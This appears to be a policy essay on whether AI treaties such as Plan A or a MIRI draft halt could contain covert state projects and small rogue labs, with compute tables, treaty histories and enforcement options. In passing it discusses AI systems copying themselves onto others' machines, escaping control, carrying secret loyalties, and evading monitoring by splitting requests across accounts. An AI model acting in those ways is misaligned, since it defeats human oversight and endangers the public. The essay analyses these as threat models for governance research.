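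The leader's advantage also shrinks when performance on a task has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget no longer gives a useful improvement, and small developers have caught up. If a harmful task has a similar ceiling, the rogue's model will eventually be as good at it as anybody's. The defenders would then have to rely on their larger stock of chips, which can run many more copies of their model, or faster ones.

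### Plan A's covert project

Plan A applies this reasoning to a state that cheats. In one branch of the scenario, China runs a covert project with 500,000 H100e. The AI Futures Project assumes that about half of the world's 200 million H100e do AI research at the start of 2029, so the covert project has about 0.5% as much compute as its lawful rivals use for research.

A reader of that branch took it to mean that the rogue project would match top human experts in about 2043 and reach superintelligence in about 2044. The reader was baffled that a cheat would need more than ten years to do about one year of work, since the scenario's unrestrained race reaches superintelligence in 2031. The project behind the scenario replied that compute drives progress and a cheat would have very little of it.

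Other figures from the same group help show how firm this is. According to Astral Codex Ten, the owner of the 1.5% of chips that governments fail to find would need "somewhere north of a decade" to gain a decisive strategic advantage. If there were 200 million chips, 1.5% would be 3 million, six times as many as in the branch. A competent Chinese effort that started a year before the deal could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving America unambiguous evidence, according to an estimate quoted under *Additional research for Plan A*. In the discussion under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, one of the plan's authors says the cheat would have about 30 times less compute than the leading labs had before the deal. That author gives the cheat around a 10% chance of reaching expert level undetected before 2040, and the deal around a 50% chance of collapsing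 or badly weakening by then.

The growth model of Whitfill and colleagues shows which assumptions would produce a decade of delay. In that model, when two labs have equally good methods, the ratio of their speeds of progress equals the ratio of their experimental compute raised to a power λ. The table gives the time a covert project would need to match one year of its rival's progress. This calculation ignores copying, and the AI Futures Project's own model is more detailed.

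| λ | With 30 times less compute | With 200 times less compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 years | 200 years |
| 0.7 | 11 years | 41 years |
| 0.5 | 5.5 years | 14 years |
| 0.3 | 2.8 years | 4.9 years |

The first column is probably the better guide, because the unrestrained race would be between individual companies, while the 200-fold gap compares the covert project with all of them combined. In that column, the delay reaches a decade only if λ is about 0.7 or more. If research depends less on compute than that, the covert project could finish while the settlement is still in force.

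### What the decade rests on

The table leaves out the most important assumption, which is how much published progress the covert project can copy. Cheaters can copy published methods but not chips, which is one reason the plan relies on hardware for most lawful progress.

Suppose lawful companies publish improvements that cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 1.5 each year. After ten years, 500,000 chips could do what 29 million did with the methods of 2029, about twice what a leading lab had before the deal. At a factor of two a year, they could do the work of about 500 million, more than the whole world had. If a tenth of the chips failed each year, both figures would fall by about two thirds, to roughly 10 million and 180 million. The plan's case against covert projects therefore depends heavily on whether governments can hold back such improvements.

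A covert lab may be unable to reproduce some advances, such as large collections of practice tasks for training, software tuned to particular machines, or methods that help only in much bigger runs. But other discoveries would suit it very well. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, researchers come close to continual learning, meaning a model that keeps learning from small amounts of data while it works. Because companies must publish, everyone learns of the discovery at once, and the AI Futures Project calls it "a huge gift" to any covert project.

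A hidden lab with a few hundred chips could also get help from lawful AI. Plan A makes expert-level systems available to everyone by the mid-2030s, and the lab could use them as researchers. According to Plan A, monitoring these systems would make this very hard to do unnoticed. One reader objected that models can be tricked into answering requests they were trained to refuse. The monitoring would have to catch a lab that splits its questions among many accounts and makes each question look like ordinary engineering, which is hard when millions of engineers are asking similar things.

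The estimate also assumes that nobody finds a method that needs far less computing power, such as the brain-like design that Byrnes expects. If such a method worked, the supply of chips would hardly limit a cheater with a state's resources. One commenter pointed out that a simulated brain running at 100 times human speed would live through 25 years in three months. On Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's computing speed, running it that fast would take only about 100 H100e, which a small lab could own.

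The performance effect protects defenders only while the leaders keep advancing, and Plan A halts them at expert level from the mid-2030s. A covert project can catch up with the leaders and then exceed that legal limit. Plan A also expects covert projects to be much more worrying if the deal begins after AI has started to speed up AI research, because cheaters would then start with better tools. It reports that members of its team had different intuitions about covert projects and that they remain substantially uncertain.

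All of these calculations concern a state. A lab with 1,000 chips has 1/500 as many as the covert project in the branch, and Rodriguez and Cox report Kokotajlo's view that even a project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the transparent projects. This is a convincing reason to think a small lab could not overtake everyone, but a much weaker reason to think it could not do great harm.

### When the defenders stand still

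The performance effect disappears under the MIRI ban because the ban prohibits the leaders from using their chips to train better models. The largest legal training run is 10^24 FLOP, and a hidden lab with 1,000 chips could do 16 times that much computation in a year.

A rogue lab would start behind, since companies could keep running models from before the treaty, some of which took more than 10^26 FLOP to train. To match a 10^26 FLOP run, the lab would need training methods about six times more efficient, which would take 1.7 years if methods improve 3× a year and 2.9 years if they improve 1.9× a year. After that, it would have to make further progress on its own, with few chips and no published research. But if it succeeded, it would have the best AI in the world, with abilities nobody had seen or prepared for.

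A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement proposed destroying many of the existing chips and the factories that make them, so that a collapse of the deal would not restart the race for ten or twenty years. Daniel Kokotajlo thought this might be as good as Plan A or better. But he worried that a covert project with 100,000 chips, which would gain little in Plan A's world, might gain a great deal in a world that had given up computing on that scale. He imagined that by 2040 negotiations about restarting AI were going nowhere, while a hidden lab had made its methods 10 or 100 times more efficient since 2030 and was a few years from automating AI research.

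The commenter replied that governments frightened enough to blow up their own chip factories would be unlikely to cheat, that spies would probably expose any that did, and that other powers would bomb the site. The cheat's chips might also last only about five years, and it could not replace them. The most interesting reply was that a smarter AI is not enough to take over. In a world without advanced robots or large computers, it would have to build robots, then factories, then weapons, and others would see this happening. Under Plan A, advanced robots and large computers already exist, so a cheat with a slightly better AI could try to gain control of a few per cent of the lawful clusters and connect its system to an economy full of robots and drones.

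Both are right about part of the problem. Under a halt, a rogue system is stronger relative to everyone else's but has less to seize. Under Plan A, it is far weaker than its rivals but would gain much more power if it succeeded. The commenter's reply is most convincing for a project that needs an industrial base, and least convincing for an attack through existing computers or with a disease, neither of which needs robots.

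The MIRI draft allows existing models to keep running during a halt, so companies could spend years using them to find and fix software flaws. Defenders would have a long time to prepare for dangers they can already discover with today's AI, but they couldn't study in advance the dangers that only a better system would reveal.

### Harms that favour the attacker

Whether a lead in AI protects anyone depends on the kind of attack. *You Don't Understand the Offense Defense Balance Pt 1* defines the balance between attack and defence as the ratio of the attacker's cost of succeeding to the defender's cost of stopping the attack. It treats the idea of one overall balance as a misconception. For example, you can't necessarily infer the ratio for a computer virus from the ratio for an invasion.

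Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, asked how the balance changes when both sides spend more. Their models of ground invasions and of attacks on software gave the same pattern: extra spending by both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later. Software shows why. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and anyone who searches with effort E finds each flaw with probability 1 − e^(−E). If the defender fixes whatever it finds, and the attacker searches with a fraction r of the defender's effort, the attacker is left on average with

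100 · (1 − e^(−rE)) · e^(−E)

usable flaws. With equal effort, that is about 9 flaws when E is 0.1, 23 when E is 1, and fewer than one when E is 5. Both sides find little at first, then the attacker finds many that the defender missed, and finally the defender finds nearly all of them.

An attacker with 0.5% of the defender's effort, the covert project's share of research compute under Plan A, averages 0.18 flaws per program when E is 1 and 0.02 when E is 5. This strongly favours the defender, but the world runs on many programs, and across a thousand of them the attacker would still have about 180 flaws in the first case and 17 in the second. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* calls this the "many-to-one" problem, since the defender must protect every weak point and the attacker needs only one. If a halt kept the defender's effort at 1 while a rogue became 100 times better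 at searching, the rogue would find 14 or 15 usable flaws in every program. These figures are illustrative and assume that everybody installs the fixes, which people often fail to do.

A defender's lead can therefore make computer attacks much harder, given time and enough work on defence. It may help much less against biological weapons, which Scher and colleagues give as an example of a technology that may favour the attacker. Nobody can update a population the way a company updates its software, and an attack can spread before anyone recognises it. Pilz and colleagues similarly argue that a very capable AI model may not easily find a cure for something that a somewhat weaker model helped to design. They also report that Garfinkel and Dafoe found that military technologies vary widely in how much they favour the attacker, and that missiles probably do.

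The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers an extreme version of this possibility in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been good or mixed, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. One of his examples is an imagined history in which anyone could make a nuclear weapon from common materials. He argues that policing and international cooperation are too weak to stop every attempt, and that among billions of people a few would want to use such a weapon even if it killed them. Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless policing and international cooperation become much stronger. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people or a halving of global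 economic output for more than a decade.

This argument depends heavily on the number of capable actors. If 10,000 groups could each cause such a disaster, and each had a one-in-100,000 chance of trying and succeeding in a given year, the risk would be nearly 10% per year and 63% over ten years. Falling training costs would increase the number of capable groups. *Would Concentration of Power Be Bad Given Offense Dominant* argues that this makes early limits on the spread of AI less intrusive than late ones. Besides terrorists, the groups might include some that build a weapon to deter others and some that try to build a superintelligence and lose control of it.

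Bostrom hypothesizes that a black ball exists but does not claim to have shown it. History gives some reason for doubt. The cost of reading a human genome has fallen about a millionfold with no noticeable rise in biological attacks, and Aum Shinrikyo failed with biological weapons despite its money and scientists. But cheap sequencing did not supply skill or judgement, which a capable AI might. A few decades without a disaster would also be unsurprising even if its probability were 1% a year.

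Plan A would itself add a danger, because expert-level AI would produce medical and industrial technology very quickly, and the tools that cure cancer could also help someone make a disease. The plan would confine AI-assisted growth to special zones that every party can monitor. This would make it harder for a rogue to obtain the most dangerous equipment, but not knowledge that had already left the zones. Scher and colleagues think it "overwhelmingly likely" that advanced AI would bring at least one catastrophic technology that is too difficult to defend against. This is a judgement about technology that nobody has invented yet, and they offer no calculation to support it.

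### One attack, or lasting control

A single catastrophic attack is far easier than seizing power. An attacker has to succeed only once and may not care what happens next. Someone who wants control has to defeat governments, armies and rival AI systems, then hold on to power while those opponents try to recover. Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive even unprecedented disasters from the misuse of AI. They consider AI permanently taking power from people a greater danger, because nobody could reverse it.

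The compute ratios above matter mostly for whether a rogue system could take control. A lab with 1,000 chips has almost no chance of outthinking a world with hundreds of millions, and this is where Plan A's argument is strongest. A faction inside a government or a large company is the exception among small actors, because it could redirect existing machines, and there would be more of these under Plan A than under a halt. In a single attack, the defenders' lead in compute helps only as far as defence is possible. It would help a lot against a cyberattack but little against a weapon that nobody can stop in time.

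The person running the system may not control what it does. Someone who misuses an obedient system is limited by their own aims and fears, and governments can threaten or arrest them. These limits do not apply to a system that its maker cannot control. Such a system could cause harm that nobody intended, and arresting its maker would not stop it once copies were running elsewhere.

An obedient system remains roughly as powerful as the hardware its owner can get, so having only 16 chips would limit it. A system that copied itself onto other people's machines could start on 16 chips and end up on thousands, and its limit would then be how well everyone else had secured their computers. Under Plan A, expert-level AI could help guard those computers, and years of research on controlling such systems would give defenders some idea of how they behave. After a long halt, there would be fewer powerful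 machines to take over, but neither the rogue lab nor the defenders would have experience with a system at that level.

The AI systems that defend against rogues under Plan A could also go rogue. One commenter on the plan argued that with millions of highly intelligent agents at work, people would lose control whatever the regulations. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo himself puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if Plan A goes ahead. That figure covers every cause, not only a small rogue system. The supervised systems that make a rogue lab weak by comparison are therefore also a large source of risk, which a working halt would avoid.

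## Keeping a settlement going for decades

A halt avoids the risks of supervised AI only while it holds. The MIRI draft has no end date, and Scher and colleagues want governments to prepare for decades, since a five-year pause might not be long enough to learn how to make superintelligence safe. Plan A needs its controls for more than ten years. Chip registries, inspectors and police would have to keep working throughout, despite changes of government.

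### How long arms agreements have lasted

According to Astral Codex Ten, the biggest danger of moving slowly under Plan A is that the deal falls apart. The closest precedents for such a deal are arms agreements.

| Agreement | In effect | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 1972–2002 | The United States withdrew to build missile defences |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | 1988–2019 | The United States withdrew, accusing Russia of cheating |
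| START I | 1994–2009 | It reached the end of its 15-year term |
| New START | 2011–2026 | Russia suspended its part in 2023, during the war in Ukraine, and the treaty then expired |
| Iran nuclear deal | 2016–2018 | The United States withdrew, and Iran began exceeding the limits a year later |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | since 1970 | Still in force, but North Korea left and tested a weapon in 2006 |
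| Biological Weapons Convention | since 1975 | Still in force, but the Soviet Union broke it in secret |

The five agreements that ended lasted about 19 years on average. If a settlement had a one-in-19 chance of ending each year, it would have a 58% chance of lasting ten years and a 20% chance of lasting thirty. Counting the two that have not ended lowers the yearly chance to about one in 40 and raises the chance of lasting thirty years to 47%. Seven treaties are too few for a forecast, and an AI settlement might do worse than any of them, because giving up better AI could cost a country far more money than giving up a class of missiles.

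These agreements ended because a term ran out or a major power decided it was better off outside, not because of a small actor. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted longest partly because it can survive failures. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and North Korea left, but 191 countries still belong. Scher and colleagues would not accept a similar record for an AI agreement, because they consider one superintelligence built outside it as dangerous as a large nuclear war.

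Scher and colleagues designed their draft to make leaving difficult. A country must give 12 months' notice and use the time to surrender or disable its large chip clusters, and other members may still attack its AI projects after it has left. They admit that sanctions did not stop North Korea. They mention stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters, but leave them out of the draft.

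If a settlement collapsed, nobody would have much reason to keep looking for hidden labs. The large developers would also start racing again, and they would probably be a bigger worry than a small lab.

### What governments could not undo

A settlement can also fail while every government stays in it. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett describes 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI. He sorts them into four groups and rates how easily governments could reverse each one.

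| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of hardware | | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new ones | Owners defeating the monitoring of their chips |
| Training thresholds | Continued algorithmic progress; new methods, including much longer inference | Training across many sites; failure of research restrictions | |
| Dangerous models | Training one; releasing one; releasing one that can operate by itself | | |
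| Politics | | Society's dependence on AI; a more divided world | Lobbying by AI companies; states refusing inspection; lack of deterrence |

The ratings are Barnett's own judgements, and he attaches no probabilities to them. Methods and model files mostly rate as harder to reverse because anyone can copy them, while officials can trace chips and parliaments can change laws. Some of the "reversible" developments could still be hard to undo. For example, Barnett says eight of the other 14 developments would make states more likely to refuse inspection, so a government trying to restore inspections might have to fix several other problems first.

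Training a dangerous model is hard to undo because running it takes few chips and nobody can prove that every copy is gone. Once such a model existed, inspectors would have to watch every cluster that could run it. The developer might have secretly extracted a copy from hardware that everyone believed was secure. Barnett also considers a model dangerous if it can greatly speed up AI research, even if it could not cause a disaster itself. He expects developers to be especially tempted to build such a model because the danger would be less obvious.

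Barnett also warns that there may be no clear sign before governments pass a point of no return. Nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many, or what a system will be able to do before developers train it. Researchers can't reliably measure whether a model could start a chain of research that leads to a catastrophic model. He therefore advises governments to act early, though they could then impose heavy restrictions to avoid a threshold that was still far off.

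He suggests starting with steps that cost relatively little, such as tracking chips, keeping chipmaking concentrated in a few places and requiring companies to report dangerous capabilities. He also suggests that governments could limit sales of AI chips to small buyers and encourage them to rent computing from cloud companies. A university, for example, could still use the chips without owning them, and fewer chips would end up in places where inspectors find them hard to trace.

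### Enforcement against a rogue

Ordinary criminal law would deal with most small labs. Under the MIRI draft, each government must punish forbidden research severely enough to deter it. Scher and colleagues point to the fines and prison terms in the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, and suggest that governments consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. Police could seize 16 chips in an afternoon, so a small lab is an easier target than a state, provided somebody finds it in time and the government there wants to act.

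A country accused by another of breaking the rules would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The executive council, initially the United States and China, could then demand closer monitoring, require the country to give up hardware, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members could sabotage a project by cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its facilities. They would have to say publicly what they were attacking and when they would stop, and could not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government.

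States have used force against nuclear programs before. The United States and Israel reportedly used the Stuxnet computer worm against Iran's centrifuges around 2010, and both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Scher and colleagues accept that these precedents show only that states can take such actions, not that the actions will work.

Some deterrence might exist without a treaty. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the major powers already face a situation they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, modelled on nuclear deterrence. They expect that if one state tried to dominate the others through AI, or risked losing control of it, its rivals would sabotage the project before it finished.

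The sabotage would escalate in stages:

1. spying on the developers
2. covert interference, such as corrupting a training run
3. open cyberattacks on data centres or power plants
4. physical strikes on them
5. wider hostilities, including threats to targets unrelated to AI

Hendrycks and colleagues think a state could not easily protect its data centres, because missiles can destroy those above ground and building underground would take three to five times as long. They dismiss a voluntary pause because states would break it without verification and the threat of force. The MIRI draft includes both, so this criticism applies mainly to weaker proposals. Hendrycks and colleagues also do not intend the standoff they propose to last for decades.

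Hendrycks and colleagues do not rely on deterrence against rogue actors (terrorist groups and small pariah states), since these are less predictable. They would instead limit what these actors can do, by keeping chips and powerful model files away from them and making AI companies block malicious use. They would also keep extremist factions from acquiring large numbers of chips, because deterrence works only if rational governments control the dangerous projects.

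Deterrence has other weaknesses against small groups. A state knows where its rival's largest data centres are, but nobody can threaten a lab they have not identified. Members of a small lab may also expect to avoid exposure. In the earlier illustration, a project with 20 insiders had a 33% chance of exposure within two years. To deter its members, the punishment would have to matter to them about twice as much as the prize. With 300 insiders and a 99.8% chance of exposure, it would need to matter only about 1/500 as much.

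Penalties would not deter some people. A person who believed that superintelligence would cure every disease, or make its owner the ruler of the world, might risk almost any penalty to build it. They might also expect to be beyond punishment once they succeeded.

A faction inside a government is harder to deal with because outsiders cannot arrest its members themselves and must act through the state that shelters it. Pakistan pardoned A. Q. Khan in 2004 after he confessed to selling nuclear technology, kept him under house arrest, and never let foreign investigators question him directly.

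The MIRI draft has the same problem, because a surprise inspection needs the agreement of both the United States and China. Officials in either country could block an inspection to protect a faction or to hide something unrelated. The draft lets the other country act alone if it has credible evidence, but a threat to bomb a building in a nuclear-armed rival's capital because 20 people are working there would be hard to believe. Pressure on the host government works better when that government does not know about the faction and would want to stop it.

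Force could also come too late. *The Closing Window* cites a RAND report on how governments might stop an AI system that was already copying itself around the world. The report examined measures including shutting down the internet and exploding weapons high in the atmosphere to destroy electronics on the ground. Barnett thinks even these might not work, since some data centres are shielded.

### The price of tighter control

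As methods improve, inspectors would have to watch more people. They could manage to watch the few hundred researchers who matter most to the leading companies, and perhaps the companies' 5,000 or so technical staff. Scher and colleagues estimate that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences and around a million work for the main chip companies. They don't propose watching all of these people, but they concede that work on a different approach to AI might involve only a few researchers and ordinary hardware. Byrnes expects superintelligence to come from that kind of work, so a government that took him seriously would have to monitor people far outside the big companies.

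Paying researchers might be less intrusive than watching them. In 1994 several governments set up the International Science and Technology Center to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs. A settlement could fund similar jobs for researchers whose work it had made illegal. The money would probably keep most of them from joining a rogue lab, though not those who believed in the lab's goals.

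Restricting ideas is legally difficult too. American law treats information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even a private citizen. The courts have never decided whether this is constitutional. Their best chance came in 1979, when the government sued to stop a magazine from printing an explanation of the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments start by restricting the publication and funding of research. They think that making dangerous work unacceptable would probably help, since most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs.

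To keep its original safety margin, the limit on unmonitored clusters would have to fall each year, so it would affect more people. A limit that started at 16 H100e would have to drop below a single chip within about two and a half to four years. It would then cover hospitals, start-ups and hobbyists who own one powerful machine, and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues think it would be wrong to monitor home computers even if governments could.

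This is one of their reasons for restricting research. They would rather monitor thousands of specialists than the computers in everybody's home, though they might also restrict the design of consumer hardware that trains AI efficiently. The choice makes sense if the research ban works. If a hidden group kept finding better methods anyway, governments would have to decide what to do about home computers even with the research controls in place.

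For now, home computers are a minor concern. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* cites Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of all the world's phones and computers, linked together. Even the Chinese government could not recruit that many machines in secret. The largest successful decentralised run has reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it used dedicated AI chips.

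The estimate covers only today's methods, though. Several billion phones and computers are in use, so 5–10% is several hundred million. Criminals have hijacked more than a million home computers at once. If a training run needed 500 million machines today and the requirement fell by a factor of 3 each year, it would need one million in just under six years, or in just under ten if the requirement fell by a factor of 1.9 each year. These figures don't account for slow home connections, which would make the task harder, but a settlement meant to last for decades would still need to address the risk.

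The strongest objection to the MIRI regime is that a government could abuse it. Scher and colleagues accept that officials could misuse centralised AI infrastructure, the monitoring of training runs and the tracking of researchers. They reply that the present course is worse, because a superintelligence that obeyed its makers might put between one and ten people in control of the world. They also note that the United States already conducts extensive surveillance and inspects nuclear plants. To limit abuse, they suggest narrow legal powers, shared international control and transparency.

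That reply works only if the alternative is an unrestrained race. The MIRI regime gives governments more power over individuals than Plan A, which would leave most researchers free to work and publish, so its defenders need to show that the extra control is worth having. The fact that governments already monitor people is a weak defense, since those who object to existing surveillance are unlikely to want more. None of the suggested safeguards would force a government to dismantle its monitoring system when the halt ended.

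Astral Codex Ten treats the burdens of a settlement as a reason to end it sooner. Some easy measures can slow the spread of dangerous training, but stopping it altogether might take "authoritarian-seeming interventions" or a slowdown of the whole economy. A longer pause would also delay AI's help against other dangers, such as pandemics and nuclear war. On this view, a settlement should last decades at most.

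### Small holdouts in other scenarios

Other published scenarios pay little attention to small actors training their own systems. In "Licensed utopia", one of ten endings in Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, the United States, the European Union, China and dozens of other countries sign a treaty that licenses advanced AI. They review the permitted level of capability every year and can raise it only by a supermajority vote. A country outside the treaty then tries and fails to steal a licensed company's model, but investigators learn that somebody has blackmailed two researchers into giving away important methods. The treaty countries suspend new licences and tighten security.

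The other ending of the same story, "Unstable pause", has the United States and China agree not to release more capable models. The agreement starts to weaken in 2031, when each country begins a limited programme to use its best systems for science, and both militaries treat the programmes as a race. No small group is involved. In a separate scenario with no settlement, a research collective removes the safeguards from a freely available model, and a wave of cybercrime follows. The small actors in these stories steal or modify what large companies have built, which is much cheaper than training a system from scratch.

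The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* is less helpful. In its scenario, the leading American company has one serious Chinese rival, about two months behind. When the story splits, the company could only slow down without losing its lead through sabotage or a last-minute treaty. The ending in which it slows down takes place over a few years, so no control has to last for decades. The AI Futures Project also says that this ending is not a recommendation.

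The lack of small rogue labs in these scenarios is only weak evidence that such labs don't matter. The scenarios start from 2025, when only large companies could train a leading model, and most end within ten years. Falling compute requirements have their greatest effect on small actors after that.

### Ways out

A regime that becomes harder to maintain each year needs a way to end. Scher and colleagues would lift their halt once researchers had spent years solving problems in AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. They would also want broad agreement that the methods work for superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single, globally monitored project to build it cautiously. Governments might add other conditions, such as a plan for mass unemployment.

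These conditions would be hard to meet during the halt. Researchers could study existing models and small new ones, but they could not test their methods on anything close to superintelligence. Some experts would probably still disagree, and either the United States or China could refuse to lift the halt. Scher and colleagues recognise that world leaders may have to weigh the danger of a hidden project against that of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. Even if the conditions were met, small labs would still be restricted, because controls on the spread of AI would have to continue while the official project went ahead.

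Plan A would first build stronger, expert-level AIs and have them work on alignment inside guarded data centres, with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. Once people were very sure that the systems were fully aligned, around 2040 in the story, governments would give them what Astral Codex Ten calls the "sovereignty layer". Human leaders in each country would still decide policy, but AI systems would have the final say over a few basic rules. For instance, an AI would control the nuclear missiles and would refuse to launch them for someone attempting a coup.

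A handover like this could solve the problem of short-lived treaties, because the enforcers would not change with each election or leave when relations worsened. Under such an arrangement, Astral Codex Ten accepts a wait until 2100 for superintelligence if the systems needed that long to be sure it was safe.

The danger is that people could hand power to AI enforcers too early. If the systems were misaligned, or if somebody had secretly built a loyalty into them, the missiles would be under the control of whoever or whatever the systems served, and the handover might be irreversible. The enforcers would still have to find hidden labs. They could search far more records than human inspectors, but the public would have to accept permanent monitoring by machines. That monitoring might be less open to abuse than monitoring by officials if the systems were aligned.

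Only stronger defences could let governments relax the rules on small actors. If a rogue system could no longer do great harm, nobody would need to search for it. Hendrycks and colleagues would let a technology spread widely when it helps defenders more than attackers, and restrict it when attackers could use it to cause a catastrophe. By that test, some controls could end before others. Web browsers receive frequent updates and can become quite secure. Power grids and water systems often run software that goes unpatched for years or even decades, because operators cannot switch it off or because the company that wrote it has closed. Replacing that software during a settlement would be slow and expensive, but it is ordinary engineering work. Defending against engineered diseases would be much harder.
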